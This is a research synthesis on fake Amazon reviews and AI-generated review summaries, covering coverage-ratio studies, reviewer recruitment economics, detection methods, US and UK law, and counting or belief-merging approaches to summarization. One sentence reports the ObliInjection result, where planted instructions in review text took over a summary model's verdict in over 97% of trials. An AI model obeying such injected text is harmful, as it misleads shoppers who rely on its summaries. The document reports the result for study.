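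Both versions appear to pool reviews from many products before comparing them. If reviews of some products are more repetitive than reviews of others, and those products also have more fakes, the pooled figures will exaggerate the difference between fake and authentic reviews. Comparing the two kinds of review within each product and then averaging the results would avoid this.

### What 16,921 product pages show

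The archive can't show how Amazon's system treats products today, so Zhai and Ching also collected data on 16,921 products from the results of 163 popular searches on September 29, 2025. They used two rough guides to which products have fake reviews. The first was whether Amazon sells the product itself, as it did for about 30% of the sample, because Amazon rarely buys fake reviews for goods it sells. The second was the product's grade, from A to F, on RateBud, a service that uses AI to analyse Amazon reviews. They treated grades C to F as suspect.

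Amazon displays how many reviews mention each keyword. From these figures they calculated a coverage ratio, which has nothing to do with the fairness measure Equal Coverage:

coverage ratio = (number of keywords × average reviews per keyword) / total reviews

| Comparison | More likely to have fakes | Less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Grades C to F against A and B | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Grades D to F against A to C | 0.90 | 0.41 |
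| C to F against A and B, fewer than eight keywords | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Other sellers against Amazon | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The gap is widest when the suspect group contains only the worst grades, as expected if fake reviews were responsible. Popular products may distort the main comparison, because they have so many reviews that eight keywords may cover only a small part of them, and they may also have fewer fakes. The third row leaves out products with the maximum of eight keywords, which narrows the gap from 0.34 to 0.24. The gap was 0.22 in a separate analysis that compared products in the same category and on the same page of search results.

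Suspect products also had more favorable summaries. Zhai and Ching used GPT-4.1 to predict, from each summary paragraph, the quality a shopper would perceive, in stars. They adjusted for the product's ratings, category and place in the search results. Relative to their actual ratings, suspect products' summaries sounded about 0.1 stars better than those of other products. Using a second model, trained to predict ratings from reviews, they estimated the difference at about 0.15 stars.

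The verdicts on individual keywords tilted the same way, by about 0.04 on a scale from −1 (a minus) to +1 (a check mark). Suspect products had around six keywords each, so this is equivalent to roughly one keyword moving up a step, such as from grey to green, on every fourth product.

### What the coverage ratio counts

The coverage ratio counts a review that mentions three keywords three times, as Zhai and Ching explain in a note. A ratio of 0.74 therefore doesn't mean that the system used 74% of reviews, though the January paper describes it that way in places. The true share is somewhere between the average share per keyword and the coverage ratio, which gives a range of 12% to 74% for suspect products and 6% to 40% for the others. These ranges overlap, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that a larger share of suspect products' reviews reached the summary.

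The total in the formula may also distort the ratio. Since 2019, Amazon has let customers leave a star rating without text, and such a rating can't mention a keyword. Zhai and Ching don't say whether their totals include these ratings, but some of the totals are so large that they probably do. Paid reviewers write text, so if ordinary customers of other products mostly leave only stars, those products will have lower ratios even if the system treats every written review alike.

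The effect in the archive is too small to explain the whole gap in coverage. Suspect products had 1.87 times the coverage of other products, but in the main January test, fake reviews were only 1.21 times as likely as authentic ones to fall in a theme. If those rates applied everywhere, suspect products would have only 1.21 times the coverage even if all their reviews were fake and all reviews of other products were genuine.

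The April figures come closer, because fake reviews mentioned 1.90 times as many of Amazon's keywords, but more than 95% of the reviews of suspect products would still have to be fake to produce the whole gap. After the adjustment for category and search page, a little over half would have to be fake. That still seems high when about 70% of the suspect products have a C, a grade that RateBud labels "Good" and Zhai and Ching call "somewhat ambiguous".

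These calculations assume that a fake review's advantage is the same on every product. The advantage might grow as fakes accumulate, because a large enough batch could determine the keywords as well as match them. The archive tests don't measure this. For now, the extra weight of individual fake reviews and the gap between groups of products are best treated as separate findings, though fake reviews are one likely cause of the gap.

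### What else could separate the two groups

RateBud bases its grades partly on the quality and apparent authenticity of the review text, so the grades aren't independent of the results they are used to explain. It also considers the timing of reviews, the spread of ratings and the reputation of sellers and reviewers. If RateBud marks products down for repetitive, gushing reviews, low-graded products will have such reviews whether or not anyone was paid to write them, and those reviews would produce concentrated themes and a positive summary.

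Amazon also objects more broadly that outside checkers have to make big assumptions because they lack its data. Amazon has an interest in the matter, but it holds information about accounts and purchases that RateBud can't see. Nobody in this research knows for certain which reviews are fake. The archive's classification is somewhat more reliable than the grades because it draws on the links between sellers and reviewers. Its errors probably make the difference look smaller, because some reviews in the "authentic" group must be undetected fakes.

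The comparison with goods that Amazon sells itself avoids RateBud's judgement but has a different problem. Amazon chooses what to stock, and it may choose established brands whose customers have more varied things to write about. Zhai and Ching's April draft states the assumption needed to rule this out. Genuine reviews must mention the same average number of keywords in both groups of products, and so must fake ones. If that holds, the arithmetic is simple:

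gap in coverage = (difference in the share of fakes) × (extra keywords per fake review)

A positive gap would then imply that fake reviews mention more keywords, but this inference fails if genuine reviews of phone chargers are more alike than genuine reviews of headphones.

They tested the assumption using prices. A seller who refunds the buyer pays more for each fake review of an expensive product, so expensive products should have few fakes. Above about $100, the differences between Amazon's own goods and other sellers' goods disappeared, both in coverage and in the tone of the summaries. This is the best support for their explanation in the live data, because a general difference between Amazon and other sellers should appear at every price.

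The price test isn't conclusive. Other sellers' products above $100 may also come from better-known brands, which would make them more like Amazon's own stock for reasons unrelated to fakes. The test also compared only Amazon with other sellers, so it provides no evidence about the larger gap between RateBud's grades. Zhai and Ching wrote in April that their result on tone was "not a causal claim", although they consider the price test suggestive.

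### Sales ranks after the launch

If summaries make products with fake reviews look better, those products should have gained sales when Amazon introduced summaries in August 2023. Like Wang and Wang, Zhai and Ching used Amazon's sales ranks; theirs covered 2022 to 2024. According to Amazon, the product ranked fourth in a category is its fourth best seller, so a lower number means more sales.

After the launch, the rank numbers of products with grades C to F fell by 17% to 20% relative to other products, so a product at number 10,000 would have moved up to about 8,000. The rank numbers of goods that Amazon sells itself rose by 11% to 12% relative to other sellers' goods, which means their position got worse. These are not percentage changes in sales, because the number of extra sales needed to climb 2,000 places depends on the category and the starting position. The first result is also imprecise,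 with a margin of error from about 6% to about 33% improvement in the version that matched products by category and search page.

The two groups had similar trends in the months before the launch, which makes it less likely that suspect products were already on the rise. But Amazon at first showed the summaries only to some mobile shoppers in the United States. Any effect of the summaries should grow as more people see them, so a jump as large in the first month as later would suggest another cause. Comparing shoppers who had the feature with those who didn't would be a much stronger test, but only Amazon has the data.

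Another problem is that Zhai and Ching recorded the grades and sellers in September 2025, two years after the launch. A product that sold unusually well in the meantime would have collected reviews quickly, and RateBud bases its grades partly on the pace of reviews. Strong sales could therefore have led to a low grade, rather than the other way round. Their sample also includes only products from the first seven pages of search results in 2025, so it leaves out suspect products that failed.

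Zhai and Ching couldn't repeat the price test on sales, because one product can rise in the sales rankings only if another falls. An expensive speaker with an accurate summary may lose customers to a cheaper one with an overly positive summary. The change in ranks fits their theory, but it doesn't show that a summary 0.1 stars too positive moved any product up the rankings by a fifth.

### How many fake reviews would it take?

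No published study seems to have added ordinary fake reviews to a set of genuine ones and measured how an LLM's summary changes. The number of fake reviews needed to shift a summary's tone, or to make it omit a rare complaint, is therefore unknown.

The closest test is *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (2023), which took films with mixed reviews and deleted either the positive or the negative ones in steps of 10% until none remained. The summaries' sentiment generally changed less than the reviews' did, and it took a large change in the mix to alter the tone substantially. If today's models responded as weakly, a few fake reviews would have little effect on a summary written from a single prompt. But deleting genuine reviews isn't the same as adding similar fake ones, and the models tested are long out of date.

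Newer research on question answering suggests that repetition could make fake reviews more powerful, since a batch of them is much like a set of paraphrases. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models answered yes-or-no questions after reading up to ten documents that contradicted the answer they would otherwise have given. The documents either made distinct points or paraphrased the same one. As the number of documents grew, paraphrases became more effective than distinct evidence at reversing the answer.

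*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that most models chose a repeated claim with no named source over a conflicting claim from a source they would usually choose. Telling them to consider credibility and repetition reduced this effect. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that LLMs may count how often words appear rather than how many independent sources agree.

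These experiments made models choose between conflicting answers. A summary can report both sides, so a repeated claim doesn't necessarily replace the opposing one. But the summary might still put the repeated claim first or attribute it to "most" reviewers.

Planted instructions are a separate danger. In *ObliInjection* (2025), text designed to take control of the model determined the verdict of a review summary in more than 97% of trials. Ordinary fake praise contains no instructions, so this result doesn't show how much of it is needed to distort a summary.

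A useful experiment would start with products whose reviews are very likely genuine and add known fakes in increasing numbers. A control version would add the same number of genuine five-star reviews of similar length. The summary should become more positive in both cases, and the difference would measure the extra weight that fakes gain from being alike. Testing both a system that picks out themes first and one that summarizes with a single prompt would show whether the problem is specific to systems like Amazon's. Zhai and Ching expect the problem to affect Apple's App Store too, since Apple also selects popular topics, but they haven't tested this.

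The same experiment could test remedies. Zhai and Ching warn that making current systems more accurate would worsen the bias, which is plausible if accuracy means finding common themes more reliably. An alternative is to give less weight to reviews that closely resemble each other, but honest customers also write similar reviews. Ten people who each write "it overheated while charging" would look coordinated, and a system that counted them as one person could remove the warning that shoppers most need.

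## Who produces fake reviews, and how well they are caught

Many of the fake reviewers on Amazon are ordinary shoppers who get the product free. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio watched sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups. On an average day in 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups. Each had around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews, though some people belonged to more than one group.

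A seller posts a photo of the product with some keywords, and an interested member uses them to find it on Amazon. This avoids a direct link, which could reveal the arrangement. The member buys the product at full price, waits about ten days and posts a five-star review. The seller then refunds the money through PayPal. About 15% of products came with an extra payment, averaging $6.24. Sellers wanted American reviewers with a history of past reviews, and encouraged them to write at length and add photos. Many reviewers had never used the product, or even opened it.

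Research assistants identified about 1,500 of these products between October 2019 and June 2020, including seven portable Bluetooth speakers. Only 94 had been on Amazon for less than a month, so few needed a first review. Their average rating was already 4.4 stars, slightly higher than competing products, although earlier fake reviews may have raised it.

### What one fake review costs

The seller gets back most of the refunded price, because the reviewer's purchase is also a sale. What remains is the cost of making the product, MC, plus deductions from its price, P:

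cost = MC + P(τ + f + c) + any extra payment

Here τ is sales tax (6.56% on average), f is PayPal's fee (2.9%) and c is Amazon's commission (usually 8% or 15%). If λ is the gross margin, (P − MC)/P, and there is no extra payment, the seller recovers the cost after this many additional genuine sales:

Q = (1 − λ + τ + f + c) / (λ − c)

Suppose two speakers each sell for $25, with an 8% commission. The worse one costs $15 to make, so a fake review costs its seller $19.37 and each extra sale earns $8. The seller recovers the cost of the review after 2.4 extra sales. The better speaker costs $20 to make, which raises the cost of a fake review to $24.37 and cuts the profit on each sale to $3. Its seller needs 8.1 extra sales to recover the cost, and so has much less to gain from cheating.

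Products with bought reviews had a lower average price than their competitors ($33 compared with $45) but a higher median price ($24 compared with $21). Few of them were expensive, but the cheapest products were not especially common. The Facebook data support the assumption in Zhai and Ching's price test that expensive products have few fake reviews. The larger refunds on expensive products can't be the whole reason, because a higher price also brings a higher profit per sale. Sellers of expensive products may sell too few units to recover the refunds quickly.

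### What happened to ratings and sales

When sellers started recruiting fake reviewers, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled and their average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. The rise in ratings faded within two to four weeks. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, but the estimates included the reviewers' own purchases. Many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time.

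In mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted a large number of reviews, which allowed He and colleagues to run a better test. They identified 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting reviewers around then and so gained few reviews, and compared them with 1,307 products whose sellers had recruited at other times. Relative to the 74, the other products' sales rank numbers fell by about 31% (margin of error about 14% to 45%), meaning that they sold better. The paper gives 45.5%, but that figure is an incorrect conversion of its estimate, a change of −0.375 in the logarithm of the rank.

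Sales and ratings dropped again once the recruiting stopped, and one-star reviews became more common. Two months after recruiting ended, one-star reviews made up more than a fifth of new ratings for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when it began. Their share would have risen anyway without new fake reviews to dilute it, but their number rose too. This is evidence against the theory that good new products use fake reviews to get noticed and then earn their reputation.

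### Two ways to measure the harm

One-star reviews show that customers were disappointed, but not what they would otherwise have bought. Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, tested how fake reviews change people's choices, using 10,000 people in the UK and an imitation of Amazon. Each participant chose one of five equally priced products of the same type (headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners) and had a chance of getting it free. The consumer organisation Which?, which funded the study, had rated one of the five a "Best Buy", one a "Don't Buy" and the rest mediocre, but participants didn't see these ratings.

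In the control group, which saw informative reviews, about 10.5% of participants picked the "Don't Buy" product. Inflating that product's star rating raised its share by 5.8 percentage points, and adding fake written reviews raised it by about six more, to roughly 22%. Participants then chose the worst product about as often as if they had picked at random. Fake reviews that admitted the seller had paid for them or described the wrong product had a similar effect. Frequent online shoppers were more susceptible than others.

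To put a value on these mistakes, the researchers asked another 1,000 people how much they would pay for each product given accurate information. Inflated stars and fake text together cost shoppers about 12 cents for every dollar spent. A general warning at the top of the search page, with tips on spotting fakes, reduced the loss by 44%. The 12-cent figure can't be applied to Amazon as a whole, because every shopper who saw fakes in this experiment had a bad product with fake reviews among just five options, and prices couldn't change.

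*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) models Amazon's market and separates two effects of fake reviews, which mislead shoppers about particular products and also make them trust all ratings less. The model combines the Facebook data with prices, estimated sales and a survey of what shoppers believe.

Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li's 2024 draft of *Misinformation and Mistrust* describes a survey that paid 401 people for accurate guesses about whether sellers had bought reviews for their products. On average, they put the probability at 42% for products with bought reviews and 39% for products without them. Another 100 people, who could read some of the reviews, gave averages of 35.2% and 34.8%. Shoppers know that fake reviews are common but can barely tell which products have them.

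The draft then simulates what would happen if fake reviews or mistrust disappeared. The table compares each case with a market that has neither, after sellers have adjusted their prices.

| | Benefit to shoppers | Units sold by review buyers | Amazon's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes, but shoppers trust ratings | −0.79% | +27.6% | +0.7% |
| No fakes, but shoppers distrust ratings | +0.15% | −3.0% | −1.7% |
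| Fakes and distrust | −0.68% | +25.4% | −1.0% |

Nearly all the harm to shoppers comes from being misled. Distrust of reviews also leads them to some poor choices, but it makes it harder for good products to stand out, so sellers compete more on price. In the draft, distrust leaves shoppers slightly better off overall, while the 2025 version concludes only that lower prices largely offset the harm from distrust. According to the newer estimates in UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, fake reviews increase the unit sales of sellers who buy them by 27.2% and reduce those of honest sellers by 4.4%.

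The last column shows why Amazon may not be eager to remove fake reviews. If it deleted every fake while shoppers stayed suspicious, it would move from the bottom row to the middle one and lose another 0.8% of its revenue. It gains from removing fakes only if shoppers notice and trust the ratings more. The draft's text contradicts its own table by claiming that fakes slightly increase Amazon's revenue, and the 2025 version concludes that they ultimately harm the platform. All these figures are simulated and depend on shoppers responding to ratings as the model assumes.

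### What language models change

Writing was not the main expense of a fake review even before LLMs could do it for almost nothing. In the speaker example, the $19.37 covers only the product, taxes and fees, and a seller who wants a "verified purchase" label still has to pay it. Cheaper writing matters far more on sites that accept reviews from anyone, where one person with an LLM could post hundreds.

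Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether people can tell AI-written reviews from real ones. They took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had ChatGPT o1 write 25 fake ones. They prompted it to vary the length and to include slang, personal memories and an average of five mistakes in every ten reviews. Then 288 British adults judged all 50.

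| | People | Seven LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 50.8% | 36% to 50% |
| Generated reviews identified as fake | 35.8% | About 9% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. People also mistook 34.2% of the real reviews for fakes. Neither confidence nor familiarity with LLMs predicted accuracy. People tended to distrust high ratings, which helped them catch generated positive reviews but also made them reject real ones and believe generated negative reviews. The LLMs mostly classified reviews as real, and Grok-3 did so for all 50. The LLMs were more likely to accept long reviews, whether real or generated.

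The models in this test date from early 2025, and today's are better at both writing and judging text, so the exact scores are out of date. None of the seven was specially trained for detection. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained for the task did well where people struggled, and other studies in which detectors failed on text from an unfamiliar LLM. They took the 25 "real" reviews from Amazon, so they couldn't be sure all of them were honest. Their test also covered only whether a person or an LLM wrote each review, which doesn't establish whether the reviewer had used the product, since a satisfied customer may have an LLM tidy up an honest review and a paid reviewer may write a dishonest one without help.

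### Screening by purchase, network and text

Estimates of how many reviews are fake vary widely. Akesson and colleagues cite an analysis of 720 million Amazon reviews that classed 42% as fake or unreliable. The analysis came from Fakespot, which offered a review-checking tool and so had an interest in a high number. A 2023 British government study, which Meng and colleagues cite, estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was likely to be fake.

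Checking that reviewers bought the product makes fakes more expensive, but it can't stop paid reviewers who do buy it. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026), Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues used public data to look for signs of organised recruitment in Amazon reviews from a 2023 collection. About one in eight verified five-star reviews were surrounded by strong signs of recruitment, compared with nearly one in five of all five-star reviews. The "verified" label is therefore somewhat informative, but using only verified reviews would not keep paid praise out of a summary.

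Sellers find it harder to disguise who posts the reviews. They recruit from a limited pool of people, so products with bought reviews tend to share reviewers. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier based on this pattern. The draft by Gandhi and colleagues puts its accuracy at 86%. A headline in UCLA Anderson Review gives 93%, but that appears to be a different measure, the chance that the classifier ranks a random buyer of reviews above a random non-buyer.

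The classifier can flag many honest products even at 86% accuracy. Suppose it is right 86% of the time both for products with bought reviews and for honest ones. If 190 of 1,000 products had bought reviews, close to the share in Gandhi and colleagues' data, it would flag 163 of them and 113 honest products. If only 20 had bought reviews, it would flag 17 of them and 137 honest products. A stricter search for tight clusters is less likely to flag honest products. UCLA Anderson Review describes one that flagged about 1,500 of 65,000 home and kitchen products.

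Overgoor and colleagues' method found 92.2% of the recruited reviewers whom researchers had identified independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that researchers had seen in Facebook groups. The other 13 may have been false alarms or unobserved campaigns. Neither figure measures what share of honest reviewers the method would wrongly flag.

The text of a review is a weak signal of whether it is fake. In Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews*, Hollenbeck explains that paid reviewers have a strong incentive to write reviews that will pass Amazon's filter. In the Facebook study, the reviews that Amazon deleted were longer and had more photos on average than those it kept, although shoppers often take length and photos as signs of sincerity.

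Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products in that study, but often too late. Half of the deleted reviews had been online for at least 53 days, while half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less. An AI summary written before the fake reviews were deleted could draw on them, and would still reflect them until the system updated it.

### How a filter can remove a minority

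Yelp's filter removes about 16% of the site's reviews, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *How Fake Customer Reviews Do and Don't Work*. That figure doesn't separate fake reviews from any honest ones removed by mistake, so deleting more reviews isn't necessarily an improvement.

A filter's mistakes matter most for opinions that few people hold. Suppose three customers report that a speaker's charger gives electric shocks, and a filter wrongly removes a third of honest reviews, which is about the error rate of the people in Meng and colleagues' test. The filter would have a 70% chance of removing at least one of the three reports. A system like Best Buy's, which needs three mentions before it displays a feature, would then leave the shocks out. Praise from 70 customers would still have far more than three mentions after the same filtering.

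The error rate may also be higher for unusual reviews. A very short warning such as "Overheats" gives a detector little text to analyze, and the LLMs in Meng and colleagues' test were more likely to label real reviews as fake when they were short. Complaints about a faulty batch of speakers may also arrive in a burst, which makes honest customers more likely to look coordinated.

One partial remedy is to screen praise more strictly than complaints. He and colleagues point out that an Amazon seller who posts a fake complaint about a competitor has to buy the competitor's product at full price and shares any benefit with other rivals. Strict screening of five-star reviews would therefore catch most paid reviews without risking the removal of rare warnings. This would work less well on sites where people can post without buying anything, because false complaints there cost almost nothing.

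Platforms could also label suspicious reviews instead of deleting them. In laboratory experiments mentioned by He and colleagues, labeling increased people's trust in a platform. Readers can then judge for themselves a flagged review that warns of electric shocks, but a summary system still needs a rule for whether to count it.

### What the law covers

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bans buying or selling fake reviews, paying for positive or negative reviews, and reviews by certain company insiders who don't disclose the connection. The FTC says the rule took effect on 21 October 2024 and lets courts impose civil penalties for knowing violations.

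Public enforcement began slowly. The FTC took its first public step under the rule on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies it didn't name, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026) notes that the letters are not findings of guilt and that penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. The Justice Department and Illinois's attorney general sued a company called Premium Home Service, along with the person who owns it, on 11 May 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Consumer Reviews Rule*. Minnesota filed a similar lawsuit at the same time, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule with Complaint*.

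The maximum penalty is about 2,700 times the $19.37 that a fake review costs in the speaker example, so even a tiny chance of paying it should deter a seller. But many sellers are probably beyond the reach of American enforcement. Sherry He and colleagues found American trademark records for about 70% of the products with bought reviews, and 84% of those belonged to sellers in China.

Platforms have fewer duties under the rule. Kelley Drye's *FTC Staff Issues FAQs on the “Fake Review” Rule* explains that a business isn't liable for merely hosting fake reviews that it didn't write or buy, and doesn't have to investigate whether reviews are fake. Sorting reviews by rating or helpfulness doesn't count as suppression, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC FAQs on Consumer Review Testimonials Rule* (2024). But making negative reviews hard to find may violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which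 bans unfair or deceptive practices in general.

The rule's main prohibitions concern reviews and testimonials, so they don't clearly apply to a platform's own summary of genuine reviews. A case would more likely rest on Section 5, which is broad enough to support Quan and Shen's argument that overly positive summaries may be deceptive. A platform would also find it harder to argue that it was only a host, because its own system wrote the summary.

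The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose consumer rules took effect in April 2025, bans fake reviews and reviews that conceal a reward. Businesses that publish reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove them. The same duty applies to false or misleading "consumer review information", which the Act defines as information derived from or influenced by reviews, and this includes AI summaries of reviews. The Competition and Markets Authority can enforce the Act without going to court and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In June 2025 Amazon settled an investigation under the older law by formally committing to the authority that it would act against fake reviews.

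The Act doesn't specify how many people must report a problem before leaving it out becomes misleading, so it is unclear whether a summary that omitted the ten reports of overheating would break the law.

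## Counting opinions before writing the summary

The system has to count the customers whose speakers overheated before its summary can say that there were ten out of 100. When a single prompt produces the summary, nobody can check whether the system counted them. Researchers have tried making the model state numbers first, choosing a sample with the right mix of opinions, and using a formula to calculate the group's overall verdict before the summary is written.

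### Asking the model for numbers

The simplest method changes only the prompt. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) told models to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a balanced summary that reflected those numbers. Psychologists have found that people reason better about "10 out of 100" than about an abstract probability, and the researchers wanted to see whether using counts would similarly help LLMs.

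The researchers used 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly split, and the rest were split three to one in either direction. One measure labels each sentence of the summary positive or negative and compares the mix with that of the reviews, with zero being a perfect match. The prompt already included an instruction to think step by step. The table shows how the scores for uneven sets of reviews changed when the researchers added an instruction to count opinions.

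| Model | Mostly positive reviews | Mostly negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 → 0.13 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.13 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.47 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.13 → 0.12 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.41 → 0.46 |

Counting helped the GPT models a little and made the smallest model worse. In one example, Llama 8B skipped the count and wrote that the product had mixed reviews, while Llama 70B began, "Out of 8 reviews, 4 are positive and 4 are negative." All the models did much worse on mostly negative reviews, with or without the count. This may be because their summaries leaned positive regardless of the reviews.

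A second measure, of how unevenly the summaries under-represented the two sides, improved by roughly 5% to 9% for every model except Llama 8B. But it got 1% to 3% worse for the same models when the prompt gave the instruction to count on its own, without telling the model to think step by step, be fair or act as an unbiased person. The instruction to count is therefore an unreliable safeguard, because its effect depends so much on the rest of the prompt.

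The fairest summaries came from a prompt that supplied the true counts. A real system doesn't have those counts, but it can estimate them by having a model label each review separately and then adding up the labels with ordinary software. LLMs are good at labelling single answers, as the Australian climate survey showed, so there is little reason to leave the counting to the model that writes the summary.

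Counting only positive and negative reviews would still hide the speaker's safety fault among the 30 negative ones, so other systems count by theme. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale*, by Boytsov, DeGenova and colleagues, describes a system that extracts the aspects each review mentions and the sentiment towards each, then selects the most frequent aspects and samples reviews to match. *Hierarchical Indexing for Retrieval-Augmented Opinion Summarization* (2024) presents a system that sorts sentences into a hierarchy by meaning and looks for clusters of popular opinions. Both systems record more detail than a count of positive and negative reviews, but they still choose what to include by popularity.

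### Sampling by topic and sentiment

A system can also control the mix of opinions by choosing which texts the model reads. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, Marozzo and Iannicelli collect the texts and label each one for sentiment, emotion and topic. They then select a small sample with a similar mix and give it to GPT-5 with instructions to cover points such as strengths and weaknesses.

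They tried three selection rules. The fastest gives each class c, such as "negative" or "battery", a quota based on its share P(c) of all the texts and the sample size N:

quota = round(N × P(c))

The software then goes through the texts from most to least relevant and adds each one unless doing so would exceed a quota. Relevance depends on how many of the main topics' keywords a text contains.

The second rule keeps the quotas but also scores each eligible text at every step, and picks the one with the lowest score:

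score = α × D + (1 − α) × (1 − relevance)

Here D measures how far the sample's mix would differ from the full set's if the text were added, and α falls from about 1 to 0 as the sample grows. According to the paper, relevance matters most at first, but in the formula it matters least then. The third rule uses the same score without the quotas. It compares the classifiers' probabilities instead of just the most likely labels, and considers every remaining text at each step, which makes it the slowest.

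Marozzo and Iannicelli tested the rules on reviews of 100 electronics products on Amazon, reviews of New York hotels on Tripadvisor, and posts on X about the 2024 American presidential election. With 20 texts in each sample, the average results were:

| Selection rule | Match with the full set's topics | Similarity to the full summary |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Quotas and score | 0.65 | 0.86 |
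| Score without quotas | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Random | 0.57 | 0.77 |

For one hotel, the model read about 1,500 tokens instead of more than 54,000. Balancing the sample by sentiment alone gave a topic match of 0.56, no better than random, so most of the benefit came from balancing topics.

Some of the advantage over random sampling may come from length, since the rules tend to pick longer texts. On Amazon, the balanced samples contained at least 50% more text than random ones. A bigger limitation is that the "full summary" is GPT-5's own summary of all the texts. If that summary leaves out the overheating, a summary of a sample can leave it out too and still score high.

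Quotas help views that are uncommon but not very rare. If ten of 100 reviews report overheating and the software recognises it as a topic, it gets two of the 20 places, whereas a random sample of 20 would miss all ten reports about 10% of the time. But if only two customers report electric shocks, their quota is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, which rounds to zero and excludes both reports. A random sample would have a 36% chance of including at least one. With 20 places, any topic that appears in fewer than 2.5% of reviews gets none.

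The order in which the software considers texts could also favor fake reviews. Zhai and Ching found that fakes mentioned nearly twice as many of Amazon's keywords as authentic reviews. Software that starts with the texts containing the largest number of common keywords would therefore tend to fill the quotas for praise with fakes first, although nobody has tested this.

### Merging the verdicts of film critics

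Belief merging is a formal method for combining conflicting sources, such as databases or experts, into one consistent position. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, by Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, applies it to film reviews so that the model doesn't have to resolve disagreements as it writes. The system has three stages:

1. An LLM, Qwen2.5 72B, reads each review and records the critic's opinion of the plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success.
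2. A formula finds the set of seven verdicts that disagrees least with all the critics taken together.
3. Another LLM turns each verdict into a sentence, then combines the sentences into a paragraph.

In the second stage, each candidate w gives every aspect j a verdict wⱼ of 1 (good) or 0 (bad), which makes 2⁷ = 128 candidates. If critic i gives aspect j a score of cᵢⱼ, between 0 and 1, the candidate's total distance from the critics is:

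D(w) = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wⱼ − cᵢⱼ|

The formula skips any aspect that a critic doesn't mention. The system picks the candidate with the smallest total, and if several tie, it averages them.

Aghaebe and colleagues tested this on 914 films from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, with an average of 94 short reviews each. For about 40% of the films in the full dataset, critics directly contradicted each other on at least one aspect. For comparison, the researchers gave the same models all the reviews and asked for one combined summary. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of ten. The table shows the scores for contrast (whether the summary makes disagreements clear) and prevalence (whether it conveys how common each opinion is).

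| Model | Contrast, one prompt | Contrast, merging | Prevalence, one prompt | Prevalence, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 | 6.83 | 6.23 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.36 | 6.71 | 6.67 | 6.93 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.68 | 6.63 | 6.87 | 6.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 | 3.52 | 6.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 | 1.31 | 6.62 |

Merging brought the two Llama models up to the level of the others, partly because combining seven sentences is much easier than combining 94 reviews. In the paper's main example, both models responded to the full set of reviews with programming instructions instead of a summary.

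For the Qwen models, merging made little difference. For GPT-5, it lowered the scores for contrast and prevalence but made the summaries more accurate about whether opinions were positive or negative (7.60 compared with 7.06) and better supported by the reviews (8.52 compared with 8.11). The paper concludes that strong models can match belief merging, but GPT-5 did clearly better on contrast without it. The method is therefore most useful to a company that runs small, cheap models on reviews of millions of products.

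### Seven critics against three

The paper presents belief merging as an alternative to majority voting. Suppose that seven critics praise a film's script and three pan it. If the verdict is "good", the three who disagree are each at a distance of 1 from it, for a total distance of 3. If the verdict is "bad", the total is 7. The verdict with the smaller total wins, so the result is "good", as it would be in a vote.

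This happens because the formula in the paper's appendix adds up the distances. It doesn't link one aspect to another, so the system can minimise the total one aspect at a time. When every score is 0 or 1, each verdict is the majority's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* therefore classes this rule as a majority operator. If critics can give scores in between, the verdict depends on whether the average is above 0.5. Three critics who give the script 1.0 could outweigh seven who give it 0.4, because the average is 0.58.

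Belief merging can prevent inconsistent majority opinions when the questions are logically connected. In the encyclopedia's main example, a defendant is liable only if a contract forbade an action and the defendant did it. Of three judges, one accepts both conditions, one accepts only the first and one accepts only the second. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable, so the court's majority opinions are inconsistent. Belief merging avoids this by considering only consistent sets of answers. Opinions about a film's script and visuals are not logically connected, so there is no inconsistency to prevent.

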